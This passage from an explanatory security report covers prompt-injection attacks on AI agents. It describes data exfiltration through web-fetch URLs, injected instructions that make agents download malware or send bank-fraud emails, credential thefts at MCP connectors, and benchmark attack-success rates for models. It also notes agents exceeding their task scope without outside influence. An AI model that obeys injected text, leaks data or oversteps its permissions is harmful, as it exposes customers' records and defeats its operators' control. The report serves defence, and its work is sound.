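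ForcedLeak required an employee to ask the agent about the malicious entry. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) required no such request, and *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) cites it as a case in which a malicious email led an AI system to send out sensitive data without direct interaction with the user.

These cases show that the theft is possible, but not how often it succeeds. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) measured how often one such attack succeeds. The researchers built an agent with one tool for searching a company's internal documents and another for retrieving web pages. The documents contained a secret about the budget of an invented Project Alpha. The researchers then had the agent summarise a blog post in which they had hidden instructions to look up the secret and send it to their server.

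The agent had no tool for sending mail, but it sent the secret out through the page-reading tool by including it in the web address it requested. This danger led Shavit to put web fetching in a separate class. Help Net Security's *AI agents can leak company data through simple web searches* points out that nobody had misconfigured the agent, which used its tools as its developers had built them.

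The researchers wrote the instructions in 89 ways and made 12 versions of each, one unaltered and 11 modified, for example by rephrasing or shortening. That gave 1,068 attempts per model. The results for the 28 models differ enormously:

| Model | Attempts in which the secret got out |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 72.4% |
| Mercury | 29.1% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 28.3% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 8.2% |
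| Hermes 4, 70 billion parameters | 6.0% |
| Hermes 4, 405 billion parameters | 0.1% |
| GPT-5 nano, Claude Sonnet 4 and four others | 0.0% |

The average attack success rate across all 28 models is about 7.5%, but hardly any model is near it. Fifteen models were below 2%, while Grok 4 alone accounts for about a third of all the successful attacks. Size doesn't explain the differences. The larger Hermes model resisted far better than the smaller one, but with Qwen3 the smaller model did better. Rall and colleagues think training matters more. They point to OpenAI, which trains its models to prioritise instructions from the developer and the user over text returned by tools. This explanation is plausible, and OpenAI's models did well, but the study did not test it by varying the training.

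Several of the most successful texts had been public since 2023. The altered versions worked less well than the originals, probably because the alterations also made the instructions harder for the model to follow. The altered versions would be more useful to an attacker against an agent with a filter in front of it, but this agent had no added defences.

The researchers tried each version only once, so the study may understate the risk from a real attacker, who can try repeatedly. They also sent the agent directly to the malicious page, which may overstate the risk, because a real attacker would first have to get the page into the agent's search results. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* criticises earlier experiments in general on this point, because they show what happens once a model has read the text but not whether it would come across the text in ordinary use. Its own tests covered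 the whole path and showed that attacks can also succeed under realistic retrieval. Retrieval is hardly an obstacle with the support agent, because employees ask it to open tickets and the attacker's text is in one.

These results are from 2025, for models since replaced by their developers. Anthropic reported much lower rates for Opus 5 in 2026, but those come from different tests, so we can't use them to measure how much this attack has weakened. The differences between models will probably last longer than any single rate. A company that switches to a cheaper model without changing its own code may go from almost no successful attacks to a great many.

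### Running code

Suppose the support company adds a tool that runs Python programs, so the agent can add up a customer's invoices correctly. An attacker who was limited to operations the company's developers wrote can now have the model write new ones, such as a program that searches the machine for stored passwords or tries to connect to other machines.

What an attacker gains by running code through the model depends almost entirely on where the code runs. On an empty machine with no network connection, he can do little more than run calculations. If the code runs on the same machine as the runtime, with the same permissions, he may be able to read every credential the runtime holds. With those credentials, he can log in to the database directly and bypass the checks inside the other tools.

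Researchers have shown that injected text can control such tools. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025) tested custom GPTs whose tools included a Python interpreter, an image generator and a web browser. Indirect injection succeeded in 92.2% of attempts on average, and malicious text in a GPT's reference documents succeeded in 95.4%. An attempt succeeded if the tool completed the attacker's intended action. The figures therefore measure how easily text can steer the tool, and are little evidence of whether the code could have escaped the environment it ran in.

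*Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) describes ZombAIs, a demonstration attack in which hidden text on a web page led a browsing agent to download malware. Once the malware is running, the attacker no longer needs the model and can explore the network with conventional tools, even if the model refuses every later instruction.

### Stealing credentials from a connector

A connector that serves many customers has to use credentials for all of them. An attacker who finds a flaw in the connector may be able to collect those credentials without sending anything to a model. This happened at Mittwald, a German web host. Its MCP server let customers connect their AI assistants to mStudio, Mittwald's control panel for websites.

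Martin (2026), in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, reports that attackers compromised 56 customer projects at Mittwald, by the company's own count. David (2026), in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*, summarises a timeline that Mittwald's managing director, Robert Meyer, published on 7 November 2026. According to this timeline, the attacker first tested the flaw on 21 October, then behaved much like an ordinary customer for several days and registered test accounts. On 27 October the attacker opened another account and exploited the flaw five minutes later. Mittwald noticed the attack on 4 November and switched off the MCP server.

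The attacker had read session tokens, the strings that keep a user logged in after the password check. Each token gave him the customer's full rights in mStudio, including access to every project the customer could open. As David explains, a stolen token also bypasses two-factor authentication, because the customer passed that check before the service issued the token. The attacker would have gained much less from each token if it had been valid for only one project or only for reading.

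Mittwald revoked all the tokens and blocked customers' API keys as a precaution. It found no sign that anyone had published customer data. KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026) reports that the MCP server was still offline on 13 November and that Mittwald was referring customers to its command-line tool. By then the company had not disclosed which check was missing, or whether the mistake was in its own code or in an open-source MCP library, so other companies can't tell whether their own servers have the same flaw. Attackers struck again on the night of 11 to 12 November, this time through a flaw in Mittwald's website, but the company found no sign that they had reached its internal systems.

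Meyer believes the attacker used AI tools, because the logs sometimes show only seconds between steps that would take a person much longer. This is weak evidence, since an ordinary script is just as fast. Mittwald did not immediately respond when Martin's publication asked it to distinguish between the two. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the attacker hijacked any customer's assistant. It seems to have been a conventional attack on a server intended for AI assistants.

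GitGuardian, a security company, found a configuration bug that could have led to a similar but far larger theft at a service that hosts MCP servers for other organisations. The bug exposed files on the service's own infrastructure, which contained an administrator's credentials with many more permissions than they needed. An attacker could have used these credentials to reach over 3,000 hosted servers and take the keys of potentially thousands of customers. The service quickly fixed the bug, and GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

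The model can trigger some connector flaws. Contentful is a service for managing website content, and its MCP server had two tools, for exporting and importing content, that let the model choose which server to contact. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Contentful/Mcp-Tools package* (2026) explains that the connector attached its own access token to every request. If the model gave the address of an attacker's server, the connector sent the token there. Injected text might well be enough to make the model give that address. Nothing limited the destination. Ordinary code could have supplied it instead of the model, much as OpenAI recommends for the order number in a refund. Researchers at Akamai found other MCP servers with insufficient validation at the back end, where the connector connects to the system it serves.

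Stolen credentials can also let an attacker move from one company to another. In April 2026 the cloud platform Vercel disclosed a break-in that had begun at Context.ai, the maker of an AI office tool. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026) reports that intruders got into Context.ai's cloud environment and probably took tokens that gave the tool access to its users' Google accounts. The intruders used the token of one user, a Vercel employee, to take over that person's work account, and from there they reached some of Vercel's internal systems.

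The settings Vercel stores for its customers' programs can include passwords and keys. Customers can mark a setting as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading it back. The intruders read settings without this mark and compromised the credentials of a limited number of customers. Vercel told those customers to replace their credentials and to mark such settings as sensitive in future. Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, but the intruders got in because one employee had connected a Context.ai tool to a work account.

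### Who could trigger these flaws, and who did

The cases look alike in headlines about vulnerable AI, but the attackers in them started from very different positions.

| Case | Who could trigger the flaw | Demonstrated or exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio | A person building a chatbot | Demonstrated by Tenable |
| Custom GPT actions | A person building a custom GPT | Demonstrated by Krut |
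| FastGPT | Not specified by Rapid7 | Published flaw, no reported attack |
| ForcedLeak | Any stranger with access to the web form, once an employee used the agent | Demonstrated by Noma |
| Contentful MCP server | Anyone who could influence the model's arguments | Published flaw, no reported attack |
| MCP hosting service | An attacker acting on the service directly | Demonstrated by GitGuardian |
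| Mittwald | An attacker with an ordinary customer account | Exploited, 56 projects |
| Vercel | An attacker with a stolen token | Exploited, some customers' credentials |

In Copilot Studio and the custom GPTs, the person who built the agent supplied the address, so neither researcher needed to inject any text. The flaws mainly endangered Microsoft and OpenAI, whose infrastructure a malicious builder could enter. They don't prove that a stranger's email can break into a cloud. But the support agent is more exposed, because the model chooses the address for `fetch_url`. If the agent's runtime lacked the same check, anyone who could submit a ticket could try what only a builder could do in Copilot Studio.

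The two incidents of actual exploitation both involved stolen tokens, and the published accounts do not mention injected text. Criminals may have easier methods at the moment, or thefts through injection may go unnoticed because the support agent's log would show only valid logins and ordinary tool calls. The cases don't show which explanation is right, but they do affect what a company should fix first. A thief took the tokens of Mittwald's customers directly from the server, so keeping the planner away from untrusted text would not have helped them, but narrower permissions on each token would have limited the loss. Narrow permissions also help when nobody is attacking, since agents in 2026 sometimes exceeded the scope of their tasks without outside influence.

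## Whose permissions a tool call carries

How much a hijacked support agent can steal from the customer database depends on which login the runtime uses. The company can use a login that belongs to the agent and serves every employee, one that carries the permissions of the employee who made the request, or one that its software creates for a single ticket.

### Three ways to give the agent access

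A *service account* is an account for a program instead of a person. If the whole department uses the agent through one service account, that account must be able to read every record that any employee may read. Truto's *Implementing End-User OAuth Identity Passthrough for Remote MCP Servers*, an article by a software vendor, also points out that the company can't revoke a shared key for one user without cutting off everyone else.

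With *delegation*, the agent acts with the permissions of the employee who made the request. A careful company passes on only the permissions a support agent could need, so the agent can't edit salaries even if the employee can.

A *task-scoped token* is a credential for one job. It covers only the records and operations the job requires, and it expires soon afterwards.

Suppose the company has 50,000 customers, each employee looks after 300 of them, and the ticket comes from one.

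| Arrangement | Records exposed by one successful attack | Share of all records | Records exposed by successes against ten employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | 50,000 | 100% | 50,000 |
| Delegation | 300 | 0.6% | 3,000 |
| Task-scoped token | 1 | 0.002% | 10 |

The last column matters because an attacker can keep submitting tickets. Under delegation, he collects another 300 records each time he succeeds against a new employee. With task-scoped tokens, his own ticket exposes only his own record, so to reach other customers' records he has to get his text into their tickets one at a time.

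As with Hardy's capabilities, limiting access to a single record works only if ordinary code chooses the record before the model reads anything. If the model read the ticket first and then asked for the permissions it seemed to need, the attacker could choose the record. Some jobs also need more than one record. An employee who wants to know which of her 300 customers were charged twice in March needs a search over all of them.

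Delegation has its own weakness, since employees usually have more access than they need. In an opinion piece for SC Media, Michelle Drolet, who runs the security company Towerwall, writes that 96% of employees don't fully use the access they have. An employee's unused access to most of her 300 records does no harm, but a hijacked agent with the same access could read them all within minutes.

### How an employee's permissions reach the agent

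Most delegation on the web uses OAuth, a standard that lets a person allow a program to use a service on her behalf without giving it her password. An *authorisation server* signs the person in and issues the program an *access token*, a string that the program attaches to each request. The service that holds the data accepts the token. WorkOS (2026) maps these roles onto MCP, with the agent's MCP client as the program asking for access and the MCP server as the service that accepts the token.

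Zuplo's *OAuth 2.1 authentication for MCP servers* sets out the exchange in 15 steps. For the support agent it would run roughly as follows:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The MCP server refuses it and points to a document that names the authorisation server.
2. The client obtains an identifier for itself and makes up a secret. It opens a browser and sends the authorisation server a fingerprint of the secret, along with the address of the MCP server it wants to use.
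3. The employee signs in and approves the access.
4. The authorisation server returns a one-time code through the browser. The client exchanges the code and the secret for an access token. A thief who intercepted only the code couldn't do this.
5. The client attaches the token to the tool call. The MCP server checks that the authorisation server issued the token for it, and then runs the tool.

The model takes no part in this and never needs to see the token. Many authorisation servers write tokens as signed data, and the support agent's might contain the following:

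```
{"iss": "company-login",
 "sub": "employee-17",
 "act": {"sub": "support-agent"},
 "aud": "customer-db-server",
 "scope": "invoices:read",
 "exp": 1794830400}
```

The token's fields give the issuer, the employee, the program acting for her, the *audience*, the *scope* and the expiry time. The audience is the one service that should accept the token. The scope lists the kinds of operation the token permits, but usually not the individual records. The database server therefore has to combine the scope `invoices:read` with the employee identifier `employee-17` to work out which 300 customers' invoices it may return. A task-scoped token would need another field for the customer number.

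The MCP server often has to call another service, such as a separate billing system. It shouldn't use the employee's token there, because the token's audience is the database server. With *token exchange*, the server sends the token to the authorisation server and gets back a new one for the billing system. The new token still names the employee and can have a narrower scope.

Logs are much more useful when they name both the employee and the agent. Suppose a log shows 300 records read in one minute. If it names only a shared service account, an investigator can't tell which employee was involved. If it names only the employee, she appears to have read the records herself. With both names, the investigator can tell which records she opened and which the agent opened for her, but not whether she or an attacker's text prompted the agent.

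### Why an MCP server must not forward a token

Suppose the company also connects the agent to a scheduling service run by another firm, and the employee approves a token for it. The scheduling firm, or anyone who broke into its systems, could use that token to read her 300 records if the customer database server accepted any valid token from the company's login system. The Model Context Protocol prevents this by requiring every server to check that the tokens it receives were issued for that server.

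A server that forwards its client's token to the next service reopens the gap, because that service must then accept tokens meant for another service. Model Context Protocol's *Security Considerations* forbids this practice, called *token passthrough*, and requires a server to use a separate token when it calls another service. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) gives two more reasons. Rate limits, request validation and traffic monitoring may depend on a token's audience, so a client can bypass them with a token for the wrong service. The MCP server may also be unable to tell its clients apart, which makes the audit trail unreliable.

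Some developers forward tokens anyway. Apollo makes an MCP server that connects agents to company data through GraphQL, a query language for web services. Apollo's *Limitations* lists token passthrough as a known limitation. Apollo defends the practice because the services behind its server often need the user's identity to decide which records she may see and to keep different customers' data apart, and many already read it from the original token.

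This is a good objection to replacing the employee's token with a service account, which would lose the benefit of delegation. It is weaker against token exchange, which keeps her identity. The developers of an MCP server for Nextcloud, a file-sharing and office platform, chose token exchange. According to Nextcloud MCP server's *ADR 005 token audience validation*, their server forwarded tokens by default, and they decided to remove every passthrough path. Token exchange requires the company's authorisation server to support it and the services behind the MCP server to accept the new tokens.

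### How MCP's authorisation rules changed

The first version of MCP, released in November 2024, had none of these rules and left authorisation to whoever built the server. The March 2025 version added a framework based on OAuth 2.1. The June 2025 version made MCP servers OAuth *resource servers*, meaning services that accept tokens, and required clients to specify which server they want a token for (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Parecki (2025), an OAuth specialist, explained that MCP servers no longer had to issue tokens or sign users in, because a separate authorisation server did both.

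The next two versions dealt mainly with how a client identifies itself. Dynamic Client Registration lets a client register automatically with an authorisation server that has no record of it. The November 2025 version recommended an alternative, Client ID Metadata Documents, in which the client's identifier is the address of a description published by its developer (Dhamsania, 2026, *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*). That version also let clients request additional scopes only when they need them (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The July 2026 version deprecated Dynamic Client Registration, although clients can still use it with older authorisation servers.

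The July version also protects clients that use several authorisation servers from a malicious server that tricks them into handing over a code issued by an honest one. Dhamsania writes in his summary that clients must now check the issuer, but he also advises starting before the check becomes mandatory. According to the more exact changelog, Model Context Protocol (2026), clients must check the issuer's name if the response contains one, but authorisation servers are only advised to include it. A client that follows the rules is therefore still unprotected when the name is missing.

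The July 2026 version is the current one. Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026), in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, set 30 March 2027 as the target for the next. Until a company updates its software, it has only the protections of the version its developers followed:

| Built to the rules of | What it may lack |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Any standard way to check who is calling |
| March 2025 | A separate authorisation server, and tokens tied to one MCP server |
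| June 2025 | Client identifiers that an authorisation server can look up, and requests for extra scopes as needed |
| November 2025 | The issuer check, and client credentials tied to one authorisation server |

Using a recent version of MCP doesn't guarantee much either, because authorisation remains optional. WorkOS reported in September 2026 that developers still widely fail to specify the target server in token requests and to check the token's audience, both of which have been requirements since June 2025.

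In May 2026, shortly before the latest version of the MCP specification, researchers at Fudan University found 7,973 MCP servers reachable over the internet, as Mittelstand Cafe's *MCP-Spezifikation 2026-07-28* reports. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) required no authentication to use their tools. Some may be public on purpose, and open access is harmless for a service such as a weather forecast. Among the servers that did use OAuth, the researchers could test 119 and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. Flaws in Dynamic Client Registration affected 96.6% of the tested servers, which helps to explain why the maintainers want to retire it.

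### Agents that work without a user

MCP's authorisation rules assume that a person approves access in a browser. If the support agent sorted new tickets overnight, nobody would be there to sign in, and the company might fall back on a shared service account. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) acknowledge this problem in *The New MCP Roadmap* and want servers to have a standard way to recognise agents that run in the cloud under their own identity, act for an absent user or pass narrower permissions to other agents.

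Part of the plan is to finish and promote support for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, an OAuth extension that ties a token to a cryptographic key held by the client. A thief who copied only the token couldn't use it. This would help against thefts like the one at Mittwald, unless the thief could also get the keys from the same place.

Model Context Protocol's *21 posts tagged mcp* describes Enterprise-Managed Authorization, a related extension that is already stable. It lets an organisation grant access to MCP servers centrally, through the system that manages its employees' logins, so employees don't have to approve each server separately. For the support company, this would move the decision about which servers the agent can use from individual employees to an administrator.

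Dhamsania reports that the US National Security Agency issued guidance on MCP in May 2026 and agrees with Microsoft that identity, scope and audit logging should be handled in a layer in front of all the servers. That way, the company's rules apply even if a server's developer hasn't implemented them. Microsoft also issues short-lived tokens with few permissions for traffic inside its own network, because a request from inside may still come from an attacker.

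Dhamsania claims that MCP never standardised how callers prove who they are, but this is hard to reconcile with his own account of the OAuth rules added since March 2025. It would be fairer to say that MCP has a standard but doesn't require anyone to use it.

### Filtering records before the model sees them

The employee's permissions protect the other customers only if the software applies them before the data reaches the model. In September 2026 Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, published guidance with three AWS specialists. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, they advise companies to limit each query to what the user may see and to filter the results before they enter the model's context. An agent shouldn't be able to open a record that the employee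 it works for can't open in the normal application.

Suppose an employee asks the agent which customers have complained about double charges. A search tool with a service account finds 40 tickets, but only two come from her customers. The company could put all 40 into the context and instruct the model to mention only those two. Text injected into any of the 40 could then cause the model to reveal the other 38, much as a hidden instruction defeated the system message in Quarkslab's medical assistant. If the search tool removes those 38 before returning the results, the model can't reveal them because it never receives them.

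The filter needs current permissions for every record it covers. This is easy in a database that already stores them, but search tools often work from a separate copy of a company's documents. If an employee changes departments and nobody updates the permissions in the copy, the agent may still find documents she can no longer open.

Software that detects suspicious behaviour by people doesn't suit agents, whose normal activity follows different patterns. Rittenhouse and Johnson therefore also recommend collecting at least 30 days of data on an agent before tuning the alarms. A token that names the agent makes this possible, because the logs then separate its activity from the employee's. Help Net Security points out, however, that the riskiest agents are already running while the data is being collected.

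### What models do with broad permissions

Narrow permissions would be less urgent if capable models used broad ones responsibly. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they do in GrantBox, an environment that uses existing MCP servers instead of simulated tools. The researchers connected ten servers with 122 tools for jobs such as managing cloud infrastructure, reading and writing files, and sending email. The servers ran in an isolated container that the researchers could reset after an attack did damage.

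A language model wrote the requests. For each legitimate one, the software picked two to five servers at random and asked the model whether a coherent job could involve them. If so, the model wrote the job and listed the tools it would need. The software discarded any job with the same intent and tools as an earlier one. The software produced attacks in the same way, but from at most two servers, and the model then added a plausible reason to each malicious instruction.

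Zhang and colleagues used 100 legitimate requests, which needed 5.67 tools on average, and 50 attacks. Of the attacks, 36% were attempts to send data out and 24% were attempts to disrupt infrastructure. They paired each legitimate request with five random attacks, for 500 runs per model in each of two modes. In one mode the agent chose its next tool after seeing the last result, and in the other it wrote a complete plan first.

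| Model | Attack success, choosing step by step | Attack success, planning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

The models sometimes asked for confirmation before doing something irreversible, especially when they had planned first. Minor sabotage, such as mislabelling unfinished tasks, usually succeeded more often. Planning first helped three of the four models, but even in the best result the attacker succeeded in 71% of runs.

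These rates probably overstate the danger from the best current models, because Opus 5 did much better in Anthropic's tests. Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they decided whether an attack had succeeded. They suggest that more capable models are easier to manipulate because they follow complex instructions better, but four models are too few to establish that, and Opus 5 is a strong counterexample.

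The study tested no defences, but its design gives some idea of what narrower permissions could do. A legitimate request involved 3.15 of the ten servers on average. If the attacks were spread evenly over the servers, about a third of the attacks that needed only one server would need one that the user's request also required. A token limited to the request's servers could have blocked the other two thirds, however the model behaved. The true share blocked may be smaller, because some servers, such as one for email, are useful in many requests and many attacks. AgentDojo also suggests that narrower permissions could block many attacks, since the tools for the user's task were enough for the attack in only 17% of cases.

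### When the attacker's request is one the employee could make

The support ticket belongs with that awkward 17%. Suppose the company uses delegation and follows all the rules above. The text pasted into the ticket contains instructions to look up the employee's other customers and send their billing details to an outside address, so the model writes a call for customer C-1043. The token attached to the call was issued by the company's login system, has not expired, and has the right server and scope. The filter also lets the record through, because the employee looks after C-1043.

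Better identity checks would not help. Such a check uses only the user, the agent, the operation and the record. All four would have been the same if the employee had asked for C-1043 herself, so the check can't allow her request and refuse the attacker's. The operating system that let Hardy's compiler overwrite the billing file had the same limitation.

A task-scoped token does better here because it ties the permission to the ticket, so the database refuses the call for C-1043. The database still allows the call for C-1042, the customer who submitted the ticket, and the attacker could have her record mailed to himself. To prevent this, the company would also have to limit the permission to send mail, so that the reply can go only to the address on her account.

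With both limits in place, the theft fails, but the attacker can still influence the reply. He could have the agent tell the customer that the company has changed banks and that she should pay her invoice into his account. The agent would read the right record and send the right person a genuine email from the support department. To catch the fraud, the company would need to know that the account number came from the pasted message and not from its own records. A token that records only who is asking and what they may do doesn't include that information.

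## Separating the model that plans from the model that reads

Narrow permissions limit what the support agent can reach, but the same model still reads the ticket and chooses the tool calls. If the model choosing the calls never saw the ticket, the attacker couldn't use the ticket to give it instructions. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the work between two models in this way.

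### The Dual LLM pattern

In Willison's design, a *planner* takes the user's request and chooses the tool calls, and a *reader* processes all untrusted content. Willison calls them the privileged and the quarantined model. The reader has no tools, and Willison assumes that it may "go rogue at any moment". An ordinary program passes messages between the two models; in the support agent, this would be the runtime.

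The difficulty is getting the reader's results into a tool call without showing them to the planner. When a tool or the reader returns untrusted text, the runtime stores the text in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can use that name in later calls, and the runtime substitutes the text just before executing them. The variable is *opaque*, meaning that the planner can pass it on but can't read its contents.

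Suppose the employee asks the agent to answer ticket 8812, a customer's question about her invoice.

1. The planner calls `read_ticket`. The runtime stores the ticket's text as `TICKET`. It also looks up which account submitted the ticket and tells the planner the customer number, C-1042, which comes from the company's own system.
2. The planner calls `query_customer_db` for the invoices of C-1042, and the runtime stores them as `INVOICES`.
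3. The planner asks the reader to answer the question in `TICKET` from the data in `INVOICES`. The runtime gives the reader both texts and stores its draft as `REPLY`.
4. The planner calls `send_email` with the address on the customer's account and `REPLY` as the body. The runtime inserts the draft and sends it.

The reader may well follow the instructions in the pasted message, but it has no tool for looking up other customers, and the instructions never reach the planner. The theft fails even if the runtime uses a service account that can read all 50,000 records.

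The bank fraud still works, because the reader writes the reply. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which uses machine-checked definitions and proofs, likewise finds that the split stops injected tool calls but not injected content in a value that the plan uses. In its example, the reader receives an email and some notes. An injection makes the reader quote the notes in its reply, which the planner's fixed plan then sends out. The support company should therefore give the reader only records that this customer is allowed to see.

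As with task-scoped tokens, ordinary code has to choose the customer's record, because the planner doesn't see the number the reader takes from the ticket and would pass on whatever it was. CaMeL, a later system from Google DeepMind, checks that data goes only where it should, and Willison credits it with addressing a flaw in his pattern.

### What the planner can no longer do

The planner has to choose every step without knowing what the ticket contains. Some ordinary requests then become impossible:

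| Employee's request | Result with opaque variables only |
|---|---|
| Answer her question about the invoice | Works, because the planner can list the steps in advance |
| Summarise the ticket for me | Works, because the runtime can show the summary to the employee and not to the planner |
| Do whatever the ticket requires | Fails, because the planner can't tell a change of address from a complaint |
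| Pass the ticket to the right department | Fails for the same reason |
| Check the earlier ticket she mentions | Works only if text in the ticket may decide which other ticket the runtime opens |

Willison allowed one exception. If the reader sorts text into a fixed set of categories, ordinary code can check that its answer is one of them and then show it to the planner. The support agent could pass the ticket to the right department, because the reader's answer would have to be "billing", "technical" or "sales".

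Even so, Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". He expected it to make assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and he warned that a single bug that leaked untrusted text to the planner would undo the protection. An employee who pasted part of the ticket into her request would also undo it, because the planner treats whatever she types as trusted.

### Six patterns with one principle

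*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six design patterns, including the Dual LLM pattern. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

- *Action-selector*: the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results.
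- *Plan-then-execute*: the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data, although the data can still alter the contents of those calls.
- *Map-reduce*: a separate model reads each document and returns a restricted result, such as yes or no, which code or another model combines with the rest.
- *Dual LLM*: the planner sends untrusted text to a reader without tools and handles the results only as variables or in a restricted form.
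- *Code-then-execute*: the planner writes a complete program that calls tools and readers, and the runtime then runs it on the untrusted data.
- *Context-minimisation*: the runtime removes the user's words from the context once the model has turned them into a query, so they can't influence how it presents the answer.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that anyone can secure a general-purpose agent with current language models, and advise developers to build agents for particular applications instead. They apply the patterns to ten applications. For a programming agent, they recommend that a reader turn untrusted documentation into a strictly formatted description, for instance with function names of at most 30 characters. The planner reads this description, so it is less isolated than in Willison's design but can use information from the documentation. Later designs differ mainly in how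 they trade isolation for information.

### Prompt Flow Integrity

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) gives the planning model an access token with the user's full permissions and the reading model a token with few or none. Company policy may allow the reading model to use tools that only access public data, such as web search.

When a tool returns data, Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI) checks the source, such as the sender of an email or the owner of a file. PFI passes data from trusted sources straight to the planner. For all other data, it records the source and gives the planner an identifier that works like Willison's variables. When the reader returns an answer, PFI attaches the sources of everything the reader saw, because any of it may have influenced the answer.

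PFI alerts the user when the planner puts untrusted data into its final answer or into an operation that the reader has no permission for, such as sending mail. It also alerts her when the planner needs to read the data and act on it, for example to follow installation instructions from a web page. The alert shows the text, its source and its intended use. If she approves, the planner gets the text itself, which allows some tasks that Willison's pattern rules out.

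Kim and colleagues tested PFI on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, after changing ten of them to involve more untrusted data. They used the benchmark's usual injections and wrote 97 more attacks that planted false information or phishing links instead of instructions.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, PFI | Tasks attacked successfully, no defence | Tasks attacked successfully, PFI |
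|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.4% | 61.9% | 81.4% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.4% | 64.9% | 39.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 63.9% | 48.5% | 63.9% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.9% | 47.4% | 47.4% | 0% |

Kim and colleagues counted an attack as a failure whenever PFI alerted the user, because the user might then refuse. The zeros therefore show that PFI detected the attacks, not that a busy employee would have stopped them. PFI raised 144 alerts over the 97 tasks, or about 1.5 per task, compared with 399 for an agent that asked before every tool call. Kim and colleagues also report no false alarms, but they count an alert as correct whenever untrusted data enters a privileged operation, even if the data is harmless. Every reply from the support agent draws on a ticket, so every reply would raise an alert.

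The zeros also depend on the list of trusted sources, which the researchers wrote by hand. It included all mail from the user's company and the websites of the BBC and *The New York Times*. An attacker who took over a colleague's mailbox could write to the planner directly.

PFI's loss of utility may shrink with newer models, since all four models tested date from 2024. Kim and colleagues examined 108 tasks that the undefended agents completed and PFI did not. In 76% of them, the planner had misused the identifiers or sent the reader a badly formed query. On AgentDojo, PFI also took 63% longer per task and used 91% more tokens, the units of text that providers charge for.

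### Handoffs without free text

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, let the planner read some of the reader's results without asking the user. They extend Willison's exception for fixed categories into a general rule. The reader may return a *handoff*, a set of fields that each have one of four types:

| Type | Permitted values | Possible field for the support agent |
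|---|---|---|
| Integer | A whole number | How many invoices the question concerns |
| Float | A decimal number | The amount the customer says she paid |
| Boolean | True or false | Whether she says the company charged her twice |
| Enum | One of the strings the developer listed in advance | The topic, such as invoice, address or complaint |

These types can't carry an injected instruction because they don't allow free text. Numbers and booleans contain no words, and the developer has checked every string in an enum beforehand. The runtime enforces the types with the structured-output feature that most model providers offer, which makes a model's answer fit a schema. A handoff can combine several fields or contain short arrays. Text that the planner doesn't need to read can still go in an opaque variable.

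The employee can now ask the support agent to do whatever the ticket requires. The reader returns the ticket's topic, and the planner picks the tools for that topic.

Jacob and colleagues put no limit on what the reader may see, because the reader can't act. This is safe for the planner, but not always for the data. If the reader sees private records and its opaque text ends up in an email, the records can leave the company, as the notes did in the earlier example.

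### Three tests of typed handoffs

Jacob and colleagues built an ordinary agent and a divided one for each of three jobs in which the planner has to act on untrusted content. In the version of May 2026, the results were as follows:

| Agent | Model | Utility, ordinary | Utility, divided | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
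| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping agent had to find and buy products in WebShop, a simulated shop with about 1.2 million items. It tried each of 500 requests five times, with each request specifying a product's features and price. A request counted as fulfilled if the agent got full marks in at least three tries. The attacker hid instructions in a review of the right product, telling the agent to leave the page and buy something else. In the divided version, the reader turned each review into two integers from 0 to 10, rating how strongly it supported the product and how relevant it was. The planner saw only the median of each score and the number of reviews.

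The test shows that the scores kept the attack out, but the unchanged utility doesn't show that the scores preserved what a shopper would want to learn from a review. WebShop has no reviews of its own, so the researchers had GPT-4o write some. The agent's marks depend on whether it bought a product with the requested features at the right price, so an agent that ignored the reviews might have done just as well.

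The calendar study is more convincing, because the agent could hardly succeed without information from the other person's emails. The researchers invented calendars for 100 pairs of people. In each pair, one person's agent had to arrange a meeting by email at a time when both were free. The attacker, posing as the other person, asked for the user's private calendar entries, and the ordinary agent revealed some in 63 of the 100 conversations. In the divided version, the reader turned the emails into a list of times from a fixed set of slots, and the planner compared them with the user's calendar. A third model, which never saw the reader's context, wrote the replies. The agent needed only times from the emails, so passing on just the list lost almost nothing useful.

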